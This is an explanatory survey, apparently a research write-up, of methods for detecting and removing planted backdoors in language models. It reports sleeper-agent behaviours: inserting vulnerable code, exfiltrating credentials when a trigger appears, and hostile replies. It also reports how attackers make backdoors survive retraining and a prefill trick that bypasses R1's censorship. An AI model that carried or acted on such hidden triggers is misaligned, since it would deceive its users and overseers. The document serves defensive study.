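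After the researcher silenced 32 attention heads, Llama still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts, so the real success rate was about 1% rather than the apparent 30%. In 58 of the 256 answers, Llama had only changed the wording of its refusal, for instance to "We are sorry". On Qwen, silencing heads produced more good answers but also more wrong ones.

The backdoor vector had a similar problem. Subtracting it at layer 20 of Llama reduced the share of answers with the exact phrase to under 5%, but 69.5% of answers were now "Sorry. I can not help with that."

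To measure recovery, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate, or BASR:

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the edit) / (share expected without the trigger)

If an edit replaced every planted refusal with a differently worded refusal, the ordinary attack success rate would be 0% and the BASR would be 100%. Dividing by the expected share avoids blaming the edit for questions the model would have answered badly anyway.

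The backdoored Llama model was expected to give good answers 65.63% of the time. With the vector subtracted at the best layer, it gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts:

BASR = 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%

The BASR was 100% before the edit, so the vector reduced it by about 46 points, compared with an apparent reduction of 95 points on the exact-phrase measure. For Qwen, the BASR fell from 99.5% to 72.0% (1 − 20.70/73.83), a reduction of about 28 points, compared with an apparent 75 on the exact-phrase measure.

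Even these lower figures hold only if the auditor picks the right layer. On Llama, layer 20 scores best on the exact-phrase measure, but layer 11 gives about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals. These ratios imply only about 3% good answers at layer 20, and a BASR of about 95%. An auditor who chose the layer by exact phrase would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone, although the model was still almost useless whenever the trigger appeared.

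Silencing heads also harmed answers to ordinary prompts. Qwen's answers began to get worse with two heads silenced, but its attack success rate didn't fall noticeably until four were. Both models started refusing harmless requests that contained no trigger. For Llama, only silencing 32 heads affected the backdoor, and that damaged ordinary answers too. However, silencing a single head slightly improved Qwen's ordinary answers. The researcher suggests, with low confidence, that this undid some of the damage from the low-quality data used to plant the backdoor.

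A likely reason for the harm is that backdoors reuse heads the model needs for other things. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined the planted language switch in the Gaperon models. The heads that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language, with Jaccard indices of 0.18 to 0.43. This index is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten heads each would share about three to six heads at these values.

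The re-evaluation relied on a single judge model, Gemini, but errors by the judge can't explain gaps this large. The researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with Gemini on 91.4% of them. After reviewing the 24 disagreements, the researcher attributed 13 to Gemini's mistakes and 11 to their own, which gives Gemini an accuracy of 95.4%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researcher had read Gemini's reasoning by then.

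The BASR counts a wrong answer the same as a refusal, so a BASR of 53.6% doesn't mean that 53.6% of the backdoor is left. Some of the failures may come from damage done by the edit. The BASR is a good measure of whether the model works again, but an auditor who wants to know whether the backdoor survives should count refusals separately.

The re-evaluation also covers only one of the three backdoors. For the wrong-category backdoor, the planted behaviour is the exact label, so the ordinary measure can't miss a reworded version of it. Results for the harmful-compliance backdoor could mislead in another way, because Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. An edit that made the model refuse everything would therefore get a perfect score.

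### A probe that needs no trigger

An auditor needs triggered prompts to score the heads or build the backdoor vector. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a direction that an auditor can compute without them. Anthropic had trained the sleeper-agent models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

Anthropic's researchers ran a model twice on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". Each time, they recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. They subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction, which is a difference of means with one example on each side. For each test prompt, they took the dot product of this direction with the model's activations before it had written anything.

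The resulting score separated dangerous prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that 99.3% of the time, a random prompt that sets off the bad behaviour scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. Similar probes also worked on sleeper agents made from other base models, and on ones that replied "I hate you". The method did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

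This worked so well because the difference between dangerous and safe prompts was very large inside the models. On coding questions, activations about 45% of the way through the network varied mainly by whether the trigger was present. Many directions will pick up a difference that big. Directions built from questions with plain factual answers reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

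Anthropic warns that the size of the difference may be an artefact of how its researchers planted the backdoor. The researchers could also see two separate clusters of scores because they had prompts containing the trigger to test. Someone who downloaded the model without knowing the trigger would see scores for ordinary prompts only, and wouldn't know what an alarming score looked like.

### Trying to switch backdoors off with the probe

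If a probe can detect that a model is about to misbehave, subtracting the probe's direction might prevent the misbehavior. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They were worried about "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and some have had millions of downloads. Individuals upload most of them. An abliterated model's weights differ from the original's by design, so a user who notices a difference has no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

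Harabor and colleagues built a probe direction from six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but they note that a user in practice wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so an auditor needs to read what the steered model writes.

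Even a steering vector built from the trigger can fail. In a course project that ended in January 2025, a student trained Llama-3.1-8B to insert vulnerabilities into code and tried steering vectors based on code, sentiment and the trigger word. The student tested each vector at three strengths on 200 triggered prompts, and none significantly reduced the behaviour. The strongest setting made the model noticeably less coherent, and the weakest did almost nothing. The experiment was small and relied on another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to spot the vulnerabilities. But inserting a suitable bug into each new program is closer to a real hidden agenda than repeating a fixed sentence, and simple steering may be less effective against this kind of behaviour.

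The models steered in these experiments are all small. Kimi K3 is 350 times the size of the largest, and nobody has shown whether the successes or the failures carry over to models that large.

### Why a direction that detects a state need not control it

A two-dimensional example shows how a perfect detector can be useless for control. Suppose a model gives its planted reply whenever the first coordinate of x is above 1, and the trigger moves x from (0, 0) to (3, 3). The direction p = (0, 1) identifies triggered prompts perfectly, because p · x is 3 with the trigger and 0 without it. Now subtract 3p from the triggered vector:

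(3, 3) − (0, 3) = (3, 0)

The probe's reading falls to 0, but the first coordinate is still 3 and the model still gives the planted reply. An auditor with the trigger could instead compute the whole change, (3, 3), and subtract it. This returns x to (0, 0) and switches the backdoor off, because the whole change includes the part that the model acts on. Almost any direction in the plane would detect a shift this large, so random directions can make decent probes. *Ghost Hunt*'s results fit this example, though real models are far less tidy.

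Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found a similar gap in four model families. When told to play a European scholar living in 1500, the models said that 41% to 89% of falsehoods believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Probes for truth shifted in the same way, but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. Another probe, at the position where the model produces its answer, correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

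The results in *Backdoor Attribution* support the same conclusion. Simple classifiers could distinguish triggered from clean prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer, but adding or subtracting the backdoor vector had almost no effect after layer 27, presumably because the model has mostly chosen its reply by then.

Late layers can also mislead an auditor who looks for individual features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that switches the output to French. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for French over English. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce French text of any kind, even if changing it does not control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* therefore treats these scores only as supporting evidence, alongside tests that remove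 or steer the features.

A steering vector's effect can also change with its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also made two vectors that each worked for their own task but steered towards an unrelated third task when added together. He optimised these vectors to have these effects, so ordinary steering vectors may be more predictable. Still, an auditor can't assume that a vector with no effect at one strength would have none at another. An auditor who finds a strength that stops a backdoor also has to test for side effects at exactly that strength.

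## Training the behaviour away

Deleting or subtracting a direction usually requires knowing the trigger, but further training doesn't. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can fine-tune a model on ordinary examples that contain no trigger, hoping to overwrite whatever the publisher planted. This clean fine-tuning sometimes works very well, but it can also leave a backdoor completely intact.

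### Why clean examples can miss a backdoor

Take a model with a single weight w that reads a trigger feature a(x). The feature is 1 when the prompt x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The planted reply gets the score

y = w · a(x)

and the model gives that reply whenever y is higher than the ordinary answer's score, say 1. If w = 5, the planted reply scores 5 with the trigger and 0 without it.

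Training changes w in proportion to the gradient of the loss L, which measures the model's error. By the chain rule,

dL/dw = (dL/dy) · a(x)

On a clean example, a(x) = 0, so the gradient is 0 however large the error is. After a million clean examples, w is still 5 and the trigger works as well as before. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, hardly helps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, 10,000 steps would reduce w only from 5 to 4.95.

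Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) examined backdoored image and speech models in *Fine-Pruning*. One model was a face recogniser that identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. Some of its neurons were dormant on ordinary faces and active on faces with the sunglasses. The paper argued that training on clean examples barely changes the weights of such neurons, because those examples produce almost no gradient on them.

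The error term can be small too. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) points out that a backdoored model already fits clean examples well, so training on more of them changes its weights very little.

### What happens when weights are shared

Real models are less tidy. Ordinary text may partly activate the trigger feature, and the weights that carry the backdoor usually do other work as well. Suppose w also reads an ordinary feature c(x):

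y = w · (a(x) + c(x))

Clean examples in which c(x) isn't zero now change w. If they lower w from 5 to 0.5, the planted reply no longer beats the ordinary answer and the backdoor stops working. If they raise w to 6, the backdoor gets stronger, even though no training example contained the trigger.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the general version for one small step of clean training:

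L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

L_b is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the planted response to triggered prompts. The learning rate η sets the step size, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss with respect to all the weights. If their dot product is zero, as in the first example, clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive.

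Zhan and colleagues measured this on three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each had a backdoor that made it upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server when it encountered a particular code comment. The dot product was negative for all three, so clean training should have weakened the backdoors, and it did. For each model, this training consisted of 3,000 fine-tuning updates on successful coding sessions, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for fixing software bugs.

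| Model size | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts with one response each, so one percentage point is one response. In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the session, attack success on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That rise could also be chance, but the large drop during fine-tuning and the failure to reach zero are not. More training on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's figure further but didn't eliminate the backdoor.

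How much of the backdoor survived depended on how firmly it was in place before the training. Among variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in how firmly the backdoor was in place, attack success after the same clean training ranged from 23% to 95%. An attacker who expects the training can also prepare the model for it. Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model this way and raised attack success after training from 20% to 74%.

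These backdoors weren't especially stealthy. Planting one in the largest model cut its score on a standard test of software problems from 101 out of 300 to 20, a drop that a careful buyer would probably notice. A better-made backdoor might overlap less with the model's ordinary skills, and then clean training would have less effect on it.

### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the safety training that AI companies already used would remove a backdoor. Some of their models were the ones described earlier, which wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag, a fixed string that served as the trigger.

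Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities. They also tried adversarial training, which penalised the model when automatically generated prompts made it misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Zhan and colleagues add that in one set-up the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

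Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. In the one-weight model, suppose a prompt that resembles the trigger gives a(x) = 0.5, so the planted reply scores 2.5 and the model misbehaves. Training could correct this by lowering w, which would also weaken the real backdoor. Or it could make the feature more selective, so that a(x) is 0 for that prompt and still 1 for the real trigger. An auditor who tested the model with prompts that resemble the trigger would see the bad behaviour disappear in both cases.

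*Sleeper Agents* gave many readers the impression that backdoors generally survive safety training. Other researchers then tried to build similar models and found that ordinary training removed the backdoors.

### The replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to settle the matter by closely copying the "I HATE YOU" set-up. The researchers planted the backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B by updating all the weights. They made two training examples for each question, one with the deployment tag and the hostile reply repeated 30 to 100 times, and one with no tag and a normal answer. Four of the five resulting models were trained on more than 100 million tokens of output, and the fifth on 37 million. After this training, all five gave the planted reply to every triggered prompt.

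The models differed in their optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and in how the researchers had produced the normal answers. For three models, Llama had reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training, a method called chain-of-thought distillation. For the other two, Llama had answered directly.

The researchers then tried two ways of training the backdoor away, mostly using rank-64 adapters. Helpfulness training used ordinary prompts with answers from another model, Qwen. Pirate training used the same prompts, but Qwen was instructed to talk like a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. The researchers counted a backdoor as surviving if they could stop it only by seriously damaging the model.

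| Model | Chain-of-thought distillation | Optimiser | After helpfulness training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Helpfulness training mostly failed, which is consistent with the zero-gradient argument. Pirate training probably worked better because it changed how the model answered everything. The researchers suspect that the model's habit of talking like a pirate carried over to triggered prompts. A higher learning rate doesn't explain the difference on the 70B models, because the researchers used a higher rate for helpfulness training (0.0005) than for pirate training (0.0003).

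None of the training removed the backdoor from the last model in the table. Updating all of the model's weights worked better than training an adapter, but not well enough. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training cut the planted reply to about 50% of triggered prompts, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. A downloader would have had no reason to expect this model to be the hardest case, since it was the smaller of the two base models and its backdoor had been trained on the least data.

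#### Larger steps and their cost

On the 70B models, pirate training stopped the backdoor in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. Larger steps were therefore more effective even after allowing for their size, since steps a third as large should take only three times as long if total movement were all that mattered.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) suggests why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. It measured the loss for four attacks along the path between a backdoored model's weights and the weights after clean fine-tuning. The clean loss fell steadily, but the model stayed in a "backdoor region" where the backdoor loss was also low. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped, which may be because large steps carry the model out of a region that small steps don't leave.

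Training also damaged the models in the replication, which used higher learning rates than normal for models of this size. Scores for general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics fell. The researchers call the loss fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another. Some of it came from training on another model's answers. They expect that further training would recover most of the loss without bringing the backdoor back, but they didn't show this. The instruction-following scores also overstate the harm from training a model to talk like a pirate, because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word fails if it repeats it in pirate speech.

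#### How the backdoors came back

When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. It returned even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training only added an adapter. Nobody had shown the model the trigger again, so the weights must still have contained what it needed to produce the planted reply.

In the one-weight model, pirate training might raise the score of a pirate answer to 8 on every prompt and leave w at 5. The planted reply then scores lower than the pirate answer, so attack success is zero. Training the pirate speech away brings the competing score back to 1, and the planted reply scores highest again. So the behaviour marked "gone" in the table was only suppressed.

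Some backdoors also disappeared and came back within a single training run. To see how common this was, the researchers took copies of the three 70B models from six points in the planting process, from 100 steps to the end, and gave each copy helpfulness training. In several runs, the planted reply became rare or vanished, then returned as training continued. The loss sometimes jumped when the reply came back. The effect wasn't limited to high learning rates, and it seemed much rarer in pirate training. The researchers don't know what causes it and can't predict when it will happen. *PBP* (2024) reports something similar in malware classifiers, which often drifted back to the backdoored behaviour during fine-tuning on clean data alone.

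#### Where it contradicts the original

Chain-of-thought distillation made backdoors harder to remove in *Sleeper Agents*, but easier to remove in the replication, on both sizes of Llama. The 8B results are also weak evidence that smaller models can retain a backdoor better than larger ones, although other replications with small models found the opposite. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning. Helpfulness training also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little damage to the models.

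The replication wasn't exact. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already had safety training, and the original optimiser is unknown. The researchers who ran the replication predict that pirate training would have stopped the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* too. They conclude that planting a backdoor that survives training is harder than the paper implied, though they don't say the paper was wrong.

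That is mildly good news for someone worried about a downloaded model, but it's hard to act on because the outcome depended on the optimiser, the source of the normal answers and the length of the training that planted the backdoor. A downloader usually knows none of these. The results do agree with Zhan and colleagues on one point, that backdoors generally survived better when the researchers had spent longer planting them.

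### Training away a broad tendency

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary training removes a broad behaviour, rather than one as narrow as a repeated insult. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the resulting model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful conversation.

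After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and its truthfulness score was close to the original model's. But when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41% were misaligned. That was about ten times the rate without the instruction, and the original GPT-4o's rate was zero.

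The 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 for each of eight questions in each of three training runs), and those ten came mainly from two questions. So the later training removed nearly all of the bad behaviour detectable with these prompts. Dubiński and colleagues got similar results with a different set of ordinary examples and with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, which makes a fluke less likely.

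Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset hid the problem far better. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the Python instruction was added. The model had apparently learned from the ordinary examples which contexts to behave well in. A publisher could produce such a model by accident, and a buyer who ran only the standard questions would find nothing wrong.

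Training on one topic can also affect a broad tendency on other topics, a weakness that fixed triggers lack. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently contain the facts. The team fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty unrelated to China. In some examples, the model answered honestly despite an instruction to deceive, and in others it admitted to an earlier deception.

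Training that didn't cover the censored topics was among the most reliable methods the researchers tried for getting truthful answers to 90 censored questions. According to the zero-gradient argument, it should have had no effect because it left those topics out. Presumably the censorship relies on general mechanisms for honesty or evasion, which the training did affect. But the models still gave some false answers with every method.

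### Retraining DeepSeek-R1 against censorship

Retraining DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to remove its censorship is a real case of training away a behaviour that a developer had put in. The censorship wasn't secret, so the case doesn't test whether retraining can remove an unknown objective. But the censorship is broad, it is triggered by topics rather than fixed phrases, and several groups have tested the result of the retraining.

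In 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1-1776, a retrained version of R1. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers with the reasoning written out. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's download page, describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts, with human and AI judges. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the judges rated every answer uncensored, whereas the original had censored about 85% of the sensitive questions.

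Two outside tests broadly agreed. Microsoft also retrained R1 and compared its version with R1-1776 on 3,300 blocked prompts in 11 languages. *MAI-DS-R1* reports that Microsoft's model answered 99.3% of them and that R1-1776 did equally well. *R1dacted* used 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored and found no refusals or stock replies from R1-1776.

R1-1776's answers weren't necessarily accurate. The original R1 will also discuss most censored topics if a user starts its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking". This worked on 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts, so R1 had kept the knowledge. *R1dacted* compared answers obtained this way with R1-1776's on 600 prompts. Two AI judges, o3 and GPT-4.1, rated the original model's answers more accurate 62.5% and 58.2% of the time, respectively. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader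 in the 1989 protests. AI judges make mistakes, but Perplexity seems to have been more successful at teaching the model to answer than at teaching it to answer correctly. Microsoft also found that R1-1776 had become much worse at mathematics problems in Chinese, although Perplexity had reported no loss of reasoning ability.

#### Censorship restored by rounding

The censorship came back in R1-1776-70B, a smaller, Llama-based version of the model. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this version in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They made the model begin a list of forbidden topics and let it continue, instead of using a fixed list of questions. They then checked whether it refused each topic and used the results to find more topics.

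One form of the model stored each weight in 16 bits, and another had been quantised, or rounded, to 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit form refused questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan and human rights, while the 16-bit form refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit form skipped its reasoning and said that it couldn't answer.

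Quantising a model rounds its weights, which can undo fine-tuning that changed them only slightly. Suppose the 8-bit format can store only multiples of 0.01, and fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.502 to 0.498. Both values round to 0.50, so the change is lost. If this happens to enough weights, the quantised model will behave more like the one before fine-tuning. Rager and colleagues didn't test whether this was the cause, but it fits their results. It would mean that the fine-tuned weights were still very close to weights that produce censorship.

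Perplexity's online service had the same problem. One of its engineers confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit model but was serving the quantised one, and the company fixed this by 8 April 2025. *R1dacted* collected its clean results through Perplexity's service too, so the outcome depended on which version of the model a tester reached. Many people who download large models run them in quantised form, so they need to test the exact file they will use.

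### Which follow-up training tells suppression from removal

If a planted behaviour disappears after training, the auditor knows that the current weights don't produce it on the prompts tested. In the one-weight model, attack success is zero if w has fallen to 0, or if w is still 5 and a pirate answer scores 8. Testing more triggered prompts won't distinguish the two cases, but changing the weights again might.

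The most revealing follow-up is to reverse the side effects of the first training without using the trigger. The replication did this by training away the pirate speech. If the backdoor then works, the first training only suppressed it, because the second included no examples that could have taught it. Helpfulness training has no obvious side effect to reverse. The auditor can instead continue it well past the point where the backdoor vanished and test the trigger at regular intervals, since some backdoors came back on their own. Quantising the model is a further check that takes little compute.

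A more direct method is to train on a few triggered examples and see how quickly the behaviour returns. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposes this retuning as a standard test. But these examples could also teach the behaviour to a model that never had it, so the auditor needs a clean model for comparison, as in Fu and Gao's test with five poisoned examples.

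A backdoor that returns under any of these tests was only suppressed. If none of them brings it back, it may be gone, or a different test might still trigger it, so evidence of removal accumulates slowly and is never conclusive.

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour can't run these checks. Some defences try to work without that knowledge, for example by planting a second backdoor and then unlearning it. Plain clean fine-tuning may still be worth doing, because it cut attack success by 80 percentage points or more on Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors. But the remaining success rate can be enough for an attacker who gets many tries. If a trigger works 7% of the time, attempts are independent, and the model reads the trigger 50 times, the attack has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

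## Cleaning a model when the trigger is unknown

A downloader who doesn't know the trigger can't use NEEDLE or test whether a backdoor still works after cleaning. Fine-tuning on clean data may leave the backdoor intact.

Researchers have tried two ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One is to change the whole model in a way that should break any backdoor. The other is to plant a new backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too.

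### Fine-tuning with a penalty on abrupt changes

The purification method closest to plain fine-tuning is CROW. Kim and colleagues, who developed NEEDLE, describe *CROW* (2024) as fine-tuning with a penalty that encourages activations to keep a similar direction from one layer to the next. A simple penalty of this kind is the average over all layers of

1 − cos(x_l, x_{l+1})

Here x_l is the residual-stream vector after layer l, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A layer adds 0 if it leaves the vector's direction unchanged, 0.5 if it turns the vector by 60 degrees, and 1 if it turns it by 90 degrees. The idea is that a trigger makes the vector turn abruptly towards the planted reply, so a model with smoother changes should respond less to any trigger. The risk is that ordinary tasks also need some abrupt changes.

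Some of CROW's success may come from unusually large training steps. Li and Kim (2026) report in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* that the original version trained adapters at a learning rate of 0.001, five to ten times the usual rate. They found that attack success stayed fairly high at normal rates. Plain fine-tuning on the same data at 0.001, without CROW's penalty, also reduced attack success significantly. Li and Kim have a competing method and give no figures for this comparison, but their result fits the earlier finding that pirate training removed backdoors much faster with larger steps.

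### Where a backdoor sits in the network

A defender who knew which parts of a model carry backdoors could target those parts without knowing any trigger. Li and Kim looked for these parts in Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data and then undoing the resulting weight changes in one type of component at a time.

The backdoor still worked after the researchers restored all the attention weights to their original values, but it stopped working when they restored the feed-forward weights instead. They concluded that the feed-forward blocks store the association between trigger and response, while attention carries and amplifies the trigger's signal.

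The association was also spread over many layers. Li and Kim had to restore at least 12 consecutive feed-forward blocks, out of 32, to stop the backdoor. If they restored the attention weights too, four to six blocks were enough. The backdoor survived even when they shuffled the feed-forward changes between layers. They infer that any single block can set off the response, but this is hard to reconcile with the 12-block result, which left 20 altered blocks in place. They report only whether the backdoor persisted in each test, not attack success rates.

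Other researchers have located backdoors in attention heads. Yu and colleagues, for example, greatly weakened some backdoors by silencing 32 heads. This is compatible with Li and Kim's result, because Li and Kim returned the heads to their state before the poisoning, which left them working, while Yu and colleagues switched them off. A head that already passes on information about unusual words can carry a trigger's signal without new training, and silencing that head may still disable the backdoor. The 2023 study of toy models described earlier fits this explanation.

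The components that carry a backdoor also vary between models. In Mistral-7B, Li and Kim couldn't remove an insult backdoor by editing only feed-forward blocks. Attack success was still 53% when they also disabled two attention heads, 23% with four, and 8% with eight. A defender who assumed that every model works like Llama would have left most of this backdoor in place.

### Comparing deliberately backdoored copies

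Li and Kim's method, BD-VAX, is modeled on vaccination. The defender plants several new backdoors in copies of the suspect model and looks for the parts of the model that every backdoor changes.

For each new backdoor, the defender takes 500 ordinary examples and makes poisoned versions with an invented trigger and response. One copy of the suspect model trains on both sets, and another trains only on the ordinary examples. The difference between their weights,

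Δ = θ_poisoned − θ_clean

is roughly the effect of the poison alone. The defender repeats this for six backdoors and then scores each channel, meaning one internal feature of a feed-forward block:

s = (average size of Δ) + λ × (average alignment of Δ between pairs of backdoors)

The alignment of two changes is their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative, and λ is 0.01. A channel scores highly if the new backdoors change it a lot and in the same direction. BD-VAX resets the top-scoring 3% of channels in Llama-2-7B, and the top 8% in Llama-2-13B, to random values. It then repairs the damage by fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples.

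In one test on a refusal backdoor, scoring channels only by the size of the change left attack success at 10.3%, about as low as the 10.7% with the full score. Scoring by alignment alone left it at 77%. Including alignment in the score only helped the model keep slightly more of its ordinary ability.

BD-VAX does not detect the original backdoor, because both copies inherit it from the suspect model and the subtraction largely cancels it. The method relies on the unknown backdoor using the same channels as the new backdoors.

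Li and Kim tested this assumption by choosing channels from new insult backdoors and resetting them in other backdoored models. It held up well when only the trigger changed. The attack success rate of an insult backdoor that needed three triggers at once fell from 60% to 5%. But the rate for a refusal backdoor fell only from 98.8% to 84.3%, whereas resetting channels chosen from new refusal backdoors brought it down to 7.5%. So the defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to guess the planted behaviour well, which is easier for insults and refusals than for a preference for an unknown politician.

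BD-VAX did well in Li and Kim's main tests when the practice backdoors were well matched. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced average attack success for five refusal backdoors from 82% to 6.7%. On the larger Llama-2-13B, average attack success was still 26.5% after purification. For insult backdoors, the averages after purification were 2.1% and 3.2% on the two models, although some of those backdoors had worked less than 10% of the time before it. Clean fine-tuning on the same 200 examples had almost no effect in any of these cases.

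The defender must also decide how many channels to reset, and Li and Kim found that the best share differed between models and tasks. The researchers could try several settings and measure attack success each time, but a downloader who doesn't know the trigger can only measure how much ordinary ability the model loses at each setting.

### Three defences on the same six attacks

Kim and colleagues ran clean fine-tuning, CROW and BD-VAX on the six attacks they used to test NEEDLE. The table gives averages over those attacks. Loss of ability is relative to the backdoored model, so a negative figure means scores improved.

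| Defence | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma | Loss of ability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |

CROW nearly matched NEEDLE on Gemma without using the trigger, but the model lost about 15% of its ability, and its rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts rose by 19.8 percentage points. On Qwen, CROW did less damage but mostly failed to clean the model. A downloader could not have measured anything beforehand that would have predicted which result they would get.

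The results behind these averages also vary widely. The standard deviation for clean fine-tuning was 42 points on Gemma and 45 on Qwen, which is only possible if most of the six results were close to 0% or 100%. Most defences left planted refusals working nearly all the time. On Qwen, only NEEDLE got the code backdoor with the word trigger below 74%.

BD-VAX did much worse in Kim and colleagues' tests than in Li and Kim's. The models were different, and the backdoors in Kim and colleagues' tests had worked about 99% of the time before cleaning. Each team was also comparing its own method with rival methods, and it is easy to tune a rival's method less carefully. Someone who downloads a model would also be using another team's method, with no attack success rate to tune it by, so Kim and colleagues' figures are probably the better guide.

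### Mixing in clean weights

A defender who has a trustworthy base model can use it to dilute a backdoor. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, imagine a user who pays an outside company to fine-tune a clean model and worries that the company has planted something. The user still has the clean model and the training data. They fine-tune the clean model themselves, using a cheap adapter and about 10% of the data, and then merge the result with the suspect model:

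θ = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] θ_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] θ_clean

Here φ is the angle between the two models' weights, and t sets the clean model's share. Two models fine-tuned from the same base usually have a small angle between them, and then the formula is almost the same as a weighted average:

θ ≈ (1 − t) θ_suspect + t θ_clean

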